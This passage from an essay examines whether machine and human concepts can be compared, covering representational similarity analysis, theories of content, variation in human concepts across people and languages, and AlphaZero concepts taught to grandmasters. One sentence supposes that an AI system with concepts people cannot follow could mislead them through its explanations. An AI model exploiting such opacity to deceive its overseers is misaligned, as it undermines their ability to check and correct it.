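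This is a good objection to comparing only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's method uses the distances in each person's full space. Suppose a rock is 1 away from a hammer and 2 away from a turtle on the three shared dimensions. The second person adds a dimension for being alive, on which the rock and the turtle score 3 and the hammer scores 0. The rock's distance from the hammer grows to $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or about 3.2, while its distance from the turtle remains 2. The turtle is now nearer, and the correlation between the two people's distances would fall. In the Nebraska case, one extra dimension among many would usually change the distances only slightly. The method gives an answer in both cases, so "undefined" is too strong.

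The question about weights is harder to answer. The method gives more weight to dimensions along which a network's activity varies more, but experiments by Lampinen and colleagues with easy and hard features showed that the amount of variation can have little to do with a dimension's importance.

Nebraska is an example of what Fodor and Lepore call the problem of *collateral information*, which is that people with different histories have different background beliefs about the same things. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), Calvo Garzón argues that Churchland cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve this problem. One of his objections, as reported by Shea, is that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange them differently.

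The order of the samples seems to matter little if similarity is enough. In the second colour experiment, the order was random in every pass through the data, and networks with the same code still agreed closely. The objection about different samples is stronger, because all the colour networks learned from the same samples with the same labels.

Shea replies that a different arrangement doesn't imply different content. On his account, a representation's content depends on what it refers to and doesn't include its relations to other representations. Both people's concepts refer to Nebraska, whatever else the two believe about it. A high correlation between networks trained on the same samples and labels would then be sufficient for shared content but not necessary. This fits the colour networks that correlated at only 0.3, since both kinds still named red samples red. It also fits the definition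 of a concept as a capacity, because two systems can have the same capacity without the same geometry. However, reference alone doesn't capture everything people want from content. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star thinks of one planet in two ways, and Shea acknowledges that his account doesn't explain such differences.

Distances also may not determine which concept in one network corresponds to which in another. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis and the Elimination of the Mental*, argues that the connectionist notion of similarity allows more than one translation between the same two networks. For example, if a network places the robin equally far from the penguin and the bat, swapping the penguin and the bat leaves the distances among the three unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell did not face this problem because they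 knew which colour sample had produced each vector, but a table of distances does not include that information.

### Matching spaces without matching contents

Second, Fodor and Lepore claim that Churchland confused two kinds of space. In a *semantic* space, each dimension is a property that a thing may have, such as the width of a face's nose. In a *neural* space, each dimension is the activity of one neuron. Laakso and Cottrell's method compares neural spaces, so it may show that two brains with different numbers of neurons are in similar states. Fodor and Lepore compare this to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which is an interesting question but not one about meaning. Showing that the states also have similar contents requires a further argument, because similar geometry doesn't imply similar contents, even if every thought is a brain state.

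Later experiments support them on this point. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) applied two very different mathematical functions to the same invented data about birds and bicycles. The resulting distances were highly correlated, but when they applied the same functions to data about dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation was low. The first result could have misled anyone who didn't know the functions into thinking they worked in similar ways.

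The researchers then trained image networks on photographs in which a single added pixel gave away the category. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and could no longer classify the photographs without it. According to the supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, some of these networks matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys as well as normally trained networks did. This happened when the pixels for different categories were related to one another much as the monkeys' brain responses to those categories were. On photographs without the pixel, the match was poor. Because these networks relied on the pixel, their match with the recordings is weak evidence that they had the monkeys' visual concepts.

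Churchland could answer this objection, because by 1998 his position did not rely on geometry alone. In a passage that Shea quotes, he wrote that a point's content depends both on its position relative to other points with content and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The pixel network and the monkey's brain differ in these causal relations, so on this view they need not have the same contents.

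Fodor and Lepore object that if the representation of red gets its content from its causal connection with red things, the representation of a dog could get its content from dogs in the same way, and its position would no longer matter. A trained network often maps many different inputs to the same small region of its space, and Shea proposes that these *clusters* have content. On his account, position shows which patterns of activity count as the same representation. The content of that representation depends on a property that the inputs in the cluster share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, the hidden layer grouped vowels separately from consonants.

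Shea's proposal answers the complaint about neural dimensions because it doesn't require single neurons to mean anything. Two networks with different numbers of units can have clusters with the same content. But he limits the theory to fairly simple networks and says it does not account for conceptual thought. In the pixel case, the inputs in one cluster might all show birds and also have the telltale pixel in the same place. The network was trained to label birds but responds to the pixel, so it is not obvious under his theory whether the cluster represents birds or the pixel.

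### What fixes content

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) raises the same difficulty for claims that networks' representations are converging. It starts from another of Fodor's arguments, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, and sometimes also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents dogs or badly lit horses, and it can never be wrong. But people who mistake a horse for a dog are wrong. Causation alone also doesn't determine whether the state is about the dog or about something later in the causal chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

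*Teleosemantic* theories try to solve the problem by appealing to function. In the classic version, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal respond to dogs, even if horses sometimes trigger it. This allows for mistakes, but it makes content depend on evolutionary history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of a person. The classic theory implies that this "Swampman" has thoughts about nothing, because he has no evolutionary history. A language model didn't evolve either, so it would have the same problem. Landau and Keren favour a later theory by Shea, in which a system can also acquire functions through learning and feedback. Swampman's thoughts would have no settled content at first, but they would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures in dealing with the world.

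Landau and Keren apply this to the Platonic hypothesis. They argue that two networks may organise images and captions in similar ways, but that this similarity doesn't settle what the networks' states represent, so it cannot show that both are coming to represent reality itself. They accept a weaker reading, that the networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data. Their criticism of the stronger reading is sound. The weaker reading is a substantial empirical claim that researchers can test without a theory of content.

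Landau and Keren are less convincing when they treat Gröger and colleagues' calibration results as a practical example of the disjunction problem. Calibration removes chance agreement, but two networks could still match perfectly while one responds to birds and the other to pixels.

Function doesn't easily settle the question for language models either. During its main training, a language model succeeds by predicting text well, so its "bird" state might have the function of keeping track of birds, which the text is often about, or of predicting which words tend to appear near "bird". Landau and Keren recommend examining what later parts of a network do with a state, as researchers did when they suppressed the preeclampsia feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That feature evidently did more than record which words go together in one sentence, but its function could still be to predict medical text.

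Some philosophers give structure a more direct role in fixing content. On structural-resemblance theories, relations between a system's representations correspond to relations between the things they represent, and Townsend (2023) evaluated such theories by extending Laakso and Cottrell's method to new networks. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, define the correspondence exactly. Suppose that $A$ is a set of birds sorted by species and $B$ is a set of network states sorted into clusters. One function, $f^\wedge$, assigns a cluster to each species, and another, $f^\vee$, takes each state back to the bird that produced it. The two classifications correspond if, for every state $b$ and species $a$,

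$$f^\vee(b)\models_A a\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b\models_B f^\wedge(a)$$

where $\models$ means "belongs to". In words, the bird that produced a state is a robin exactly when the state belongs to the robin cluster. Unlike a correlation between distances, this definition includes a link from each state to a thing in the world.

Mamak and Miłkowski then relax the condition so that it has to hold only for some states and some species. Such a correspondence is very easy to find, so their account depends mostly on their other requirement, that the system must use the correspondence. The system must refer to something, identify its characteristics, and evaluate the information, for example by checking whether different sources agree. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but does none of this. The requirement also suggests an approach to the disjunction problem. If a system's dog state becomes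 active at the sight of a dim shape, and the system revises its judgment when it hears the shape neigh, it treats the first response as a mistake. This is evidence that the state was about dogs alone, not about dogs or badly lit horses.

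## Whether humans share one conceptual structure

Asking whether a machine's concept of a bird matches ours assumes that people share one concept of a bird. Researchers usually get the human side of the comparison by pooling many people's answers, as they did for the THINGS similarities and CUB's species labels. Pooling is reasonable if people share one conceptual structure and differ only by accident, but it isn't obvious what that structure would be.

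### What people might have in common

One candidate for a shared conceptual structure is *core knowledge*, a small set of concepts that evolution may have given every infant. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others propose that it covers objects, agents, places and approximate numbers. Infants a few months old look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid wall, as if they had expected it to stop. Core knowledge would explain why people with very different upbringings agree on what counts as a single object. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* describes a broader universalist view, in which common concepts such as SUN, WATER and HUMAN come from a conceptual space that is part of our biology. The main problem with core knowledge is that it covers so little. Concepts such as OBJECT and AGENT don't explain most word meanings, and children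 still revise basic ideas of quantity, such as the belief that a taller glass holds more juice.

People might instead share the rules by which they form concepts. In a 2015 paper, Kaj Sotala reviewed evidence that the brain uses a fairly limited set of such rules. If so, developers could build the rules into a machine and let it form its own concepts. But the same rules can produce different concepts from different experiences, so they would not give researchers a single structure to copy.

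Universal grammar would explain how children everywhere learn a language from limited examples, and why people supposedly cannot learn certain impossible languages. The linguists Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued in 2009 that hardly any features occur in all languages. Even if they are wrong, a grammar determines how words combine but not what most of them mean, so two people can agree about the grammar of every English sentence and still disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale.

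People may agree because the world already contains kinds for them to notice. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr reported that the people he lived with in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished. But many categories, such as WEED, depend on human purposes, and even where natural kinds exist, people's categories don't always match them. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, yet people call it a fish. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) mention a case in which the US Supreme Court counted the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than botany.

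Finally, people may share practices for using words. English speakers apply "bird" to much the same animals, correct children who apply it to bats, and defer to experts about hard cases. This would explain how they communicate without having identical ideas, and why language models pick up so much human structure from text. *Mind Melds* reports that verbal labels also bring people's representations closer together. For example, people who arrange colours by name will all group the blues together.

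However, agreement in use can be shallow. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, and questions the assumption that everyone has much the same competence with a simple word like "spoon". The linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths. Communities also have their own practices, so practices would provide many targets instead of one.

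### Arguments against a common core

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Some involve competition, some luck and some skill, but he found no feature that all of them have. He compared them to a family whose members share noses, builds and tempers in different combinations.

Different people's versions of one concept may also overlap without sharing a common core. Suppose Ana recognises birds by feathers and flight, Ben by flight and song, and Cleo by song and feathers. Any two of them share a feature, but no feature is shared by all three. They could still talk about birds for years with few misunderstandings. A researcher who looked for their shared core would find nothing, and one who pooled their answers would list three features, although each person uses only two.

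Wittgenstein's argument that no feature is common to all games depends on how thoroughly people have searched for one. The philosopher Bernard Suits later defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which covers surprisingly many cases. Even so, people probably don't recognise games by using a definition that took philosophers decades to find.

W. V. Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) applies even to people who agree about everything they say. Quine imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate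 "the same". If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit part", that phrase can be translated as "part of the same animal", and the translation still fits the speaker's answers. Quine concluded that different translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

More similarity judgments would not show whether someone thinks in rabbits or rabbit stages, because they would choose the same odd one out either way. One reply to Quine is that children seem to assume a new word names a whole object. This explains why the linguist guesses "rabbit", but Quine could answer that it doesn't make the other translation manuals wrong. His argument matters little to someone who wants to predict people's answers, since the rival manuals lead to the same predictions. It is a bigger problem for anyone who, like Fodor and Lepore, wants sameness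 of meaning.

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of a wholly alien set of concepts. To understand a speaker, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about their surroundings. If nothing the speaker utters can be translated, the interpreter has no evidence that the sounds are language. If most of it can be translated, the two already agree about much, and it may be arbitrary whether to treat their remaining differences as differences of concept or of opinion. For example, someone who calls a whale a fish may have a different concept of fish, or may just be wrong about whales.

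Davidson's argument doesn't give researchers a universal conceptual scheme to aim for. He concluded that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being one either. His argument also allows any number of local differences. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson confused what exists with what we could recognise. In his example, people who never developed beyond the age of nine could not understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand.

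People tend to believe in essences, which psychologists call *psychological essentialism*. Most of those who say that the surgically altered dog is still a dog seem to think that something hidden makes it one. In experiments by Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman, even young children expected a cow raised among pigs to moo. But this belief is not evidence that essences exist, and biologists treat a species as a varying population with a common ancestry, without needing a hidden feature that every member has. A shared belief that birds have an essence also doesn't show that people's concepts of a bird have one.

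Similarity judgments seem to be an incomplete target. The psychologist Hampton distinguishes everyday concepts based on similarity from other types, including essentialist kinds and logical or mathematical concepts. For example, whether a number is prime depends on its divisors, regardless of how much it resembles other primes.

### How many versions of a concept people hold

Marti and colleagues tried to measure how much people's concepts of ten animals and ten US politicians differ. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each a single target. Someone given "finch", for example, saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time.

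The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a model that leaves the number of groups open. Its prior lets people join one at a time. If $m$ people have already joined and $x_i$ of them are in group $i$, the probabilities for the next person are

$$P(\text{join group }i)=\frac{x_i}{m+1},\qquad P(\text{start a new group})=\frac{1}{m+1}$$

This prior favours a few large groups, but people's answers can outweigh it because, under the model, members of a group tend to answer alike. Marti and colleagues set the noise level so that two people in the same group would agree on 88% of questions, which is how often people gave the same answer when asked twice. They treated each group as one version of the concept.

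In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Each range in the table covers the ten concepts in one set.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Versions found from similarities | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Versions found from features | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a version (similarities) | 14–70% | 13–33% |

The last row matters more than the number of versions. If $p_i$ is the share of people with version $i$, the chance that two people share a version is $\sum_i p_i^2$. With five equally common versions, this is 20%. If 80% of people hold one version and 5% hold each of the other four, it is 65%. Two strangers are therefore unlikely to share a version of any of the politicians, but they may well share a version of some animals.

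Marti and colleagues also estimated how many versions their sample had missed. They used a method from ecology that builds on this formula for the number of species in an area:

$$\hat S=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $S_{\text{obs}}$ the number of groups found, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the number of groups with one and two members. If 90 people form ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members, the estimate is about 14. When many groups have only one member, a larger sample would probably reveal more versions. The full method gave estimates of about 6 to 50 versions per concept.

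These totals could be too high or too low. Unlike the THINGS team, the researchers excluded nobody for careless answering, and a careless participant can easily become a one-person group. The 88% may also overstate consistency, since people answered both times in one session and could remember their first answer. If so, the model would count some noise as extra versions. But Marti and colleagues point out that more questions could reveal further differences.

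They also report that people agreed with one another 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. The 33% can't be a literal rate of agreement on questions with two options, because two people agree about half the time when a question divides people evenly, and more often when the division is uneven. It must come from a different measure or an error.

Different answers may not reveal different concepts. Someone who says a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken may be thinking of where it lives, while knowing that it is a bird. The feature questions partly address this because each covers one property. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that this division may reflect different ideas of gracefulness. The two experiments are good evidence of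 stable differences in how people think about animals and politicians, but weaker evidence about the number of separate concepts.

People also overlook these differences. When participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, their guesses stayed near two thirds whether almost nobody agreed or 80% did.

### How word meanings differ between languages

All of these participants lived in one country. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. It tested whether the words closest in meaning to a word in one language corresponded to those closest to its translation in another. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship aligned best, while those for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. Languages also aligned better if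 their speakers lived closer together, had more similar cultures or shared more history.

Names for natural kinds were not among the best aligned, as they should have been if the world alone fixed what words mean. But this result is compatible with Mayr's experience in New Guinea. Two communities can apply their words for salmon to exactly the same fish, while one mentions salmon alongside rivers and boats and the other alongside rice and restaurants. They would share the category but relate it to other things differently. Comparisons based on texts can also pick up differences in what people write about, which need not be differences in what they think.

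*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Meanings varied less within a domain than between domains. For example, languages might agree on how animals relate to one another but differ on how animals relate to food. A target based only on animals could therefore seem more universal than one that covers many domains. Concrete meanings also varied less than abstract ones. Number and kinship words must be exceptions to this pattern, since they are fairly abstract yet aligned best in the study by Thompson and colleagues.

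Brain recordings also show partly shared structure. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* analysed English and Mandarin speakers separately and found several corresponding dimensions. The positions of concepts on these dimensions correlated between the groups at 0.55 for how verbal a concept is, 0.45 for how much it depends on rules and 0.42 for social content. The two groups thus seem to organise abstract concepts along some of the same dimensions, but don't put each concept in the same place.

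### What averaging does to a target

Averaging reduces random errors, so it works well when people share a structure but report it imperfectly. If they have different structures, the average may describe nobody. Suppose half of a group judges by ancestry and gives the penguin a similarity of 3 to the robin and 0 to the seal. The other half judges by habitat and gives the opposite numbers. On average, the penguin is equally similar to both, at 1.5, although every person finds one clearly closer.

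Pooled answers don't separate individual doubt from disagreement between confident groups. A network trained on AligNet's soft labels may therefore learn to be uncertain about cases where each person is confident. Comparing a model with the noise ceiling hides the same problem, because the ceiling counts stable disagreement as noise.

Majority votes can go wrong in a different way. Suppose three people rank animals by similarity to a penguin:

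| Person | Most similar | Second | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | chicken | seal | salmon |
| Ben | seal | salmon | chicken |
| Cleo | salmon | chicken | seal |

Two of the three people rank the chicken above the seal, two rank the seal above the salmon, and two rank the salmon above the chicken. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no set of similarity scores can match a target built from their majority votes, because the chicken would have to score higher than itself.

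Researchers can avoid some of this by recording who gave each answer and fitting a separate structure for each group or person. That requires many answers from the same people, whereas large collections usually have only a few answers from each person. A single average is still reasonable for predicting how a randomly chosen participant will answer. It is harder to justify as a standard of correctness for a system that people from many communities will use, because the most common background in the sample counts the most.

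### Concepts that people lack

A target can also omit a concept because the people who supplied the target didn't have that concept. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim uses the Korean *jeong* as an example. Her short explanation gives an English speaker a rough idea of the feeling, but she says the listener would have to learn much about Korean culture, and new concepts with it, to truly understand it. Kim then represents human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles and argues that the gap between them may be even larger than the gap between people. Her example also makes it unclear what the human circle should contain. *Jeong* is outside the circle if it includes only concepts everyone has, but if it includes every concept anyone has, no single person has them all.

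Sotala asks what happens to old concepts when a machine acquires new ones. He imagines creatures on a flat surface who know only two dimensions. They forbid entry to a rectangle, then discover height and have to decide whether they may pass over it. Landowners faced this question when aeroplanes arrived, since nobody had needed to decide how far up a person's land extended. In Sotala's account, people settled it by consulting what they already valued. High flights did landowners little harm, and asking every landowner's permission would have made flying impractical.

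Sotala hopes that a machine could extend its concepts in a similar way, using rewards defined over its old picture of the world. A physicist who learns that location is less well defined than it seemed still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window. Sotala grants that he has no rigorous version of it. The proposal also depends on whose values the machine consults, because a landowner who cared more about control than travel might have extended OWNERSHIP up to the sky.

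New concepts also make a system harder to check. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. If people can't follow a system's concepts, they have to rely on its explanations, which makes it easier for the system to mislead them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a way to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) searched for concepts that the program had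 and people did not.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that distinguished them:

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every step }t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the worse continuation. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries keeps most of the entries at zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so the search also needs a condition such as a minimum margin. For a concept that a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

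To narrow down the candidates, the researchers first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

The researchers then tested each concept for novelty. They tried to rebuild its vector from a fixed number of directions derived from human games, and again from the same number derived from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This eliminated another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Passing the test means that a concept fits AlphaZero's representations of its own games better than its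 representations of human games. A human player could still have the idea without having played it in those games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final experiment. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

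| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the 6% gain it reports fits 7 of 16.) Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

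What the grandmasters learned is less clear. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for pieces worth six. This gave AlphaZero a better long-term position but no immediate win. A grandmaster who had seen several such solutions might start looking for quiet, strange-looking moves without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped test this possibility, as the equivalent control did for the network.

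The researchers also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters knew many of the ingredients, such as provoking a weakness, but found the combinations new, and one called an idea "not natural". Davidson's argument allows this kind of local difference against a large background of agreement. The selection process made such a result likely, because it discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. The study shows that the best human players can probably learn some machine concepts, but not how strange the discarded ones were.

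### Whether copying people would exclude new concepts

The answer depends on how strictly the model has to copy human concepts. A concept bottleneck without leakage excludes every concept that isn't on its list. A list written by chess players for AlphaZero before the study would probably have lacked some of the ideas that the grandmasters later found new.

Matching human similarities is less restrictive. If a network matches people's distances between the 1,854 THINGS objects exactly, and then gains a new dimension on which all of these objects are zero, two objects that were $d$ apart are still $\sqrt{d^2+0^2}=d$ apart. The network therefore still matches people's distances, but the new dimension might distinguish chess positions, proteins or kinds of affection that no participant had judged. Similarly, English speakers can learn what *jeong* means without changing how similar they think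 robins and penguins are.

Matching human judgments conflicts with learning a new concept only if the concept changes relations that people have already judged. Many people came to see whales as less like fish after learning about ancestry, and penalizing a network for departing from earlier human judgments would have discouraged the same change. Developers can weaken the penalty or apply it only to familiar items. But the network can then form concepts that people don't have, and a high similarity score on familiar items gives no information about those concepts.
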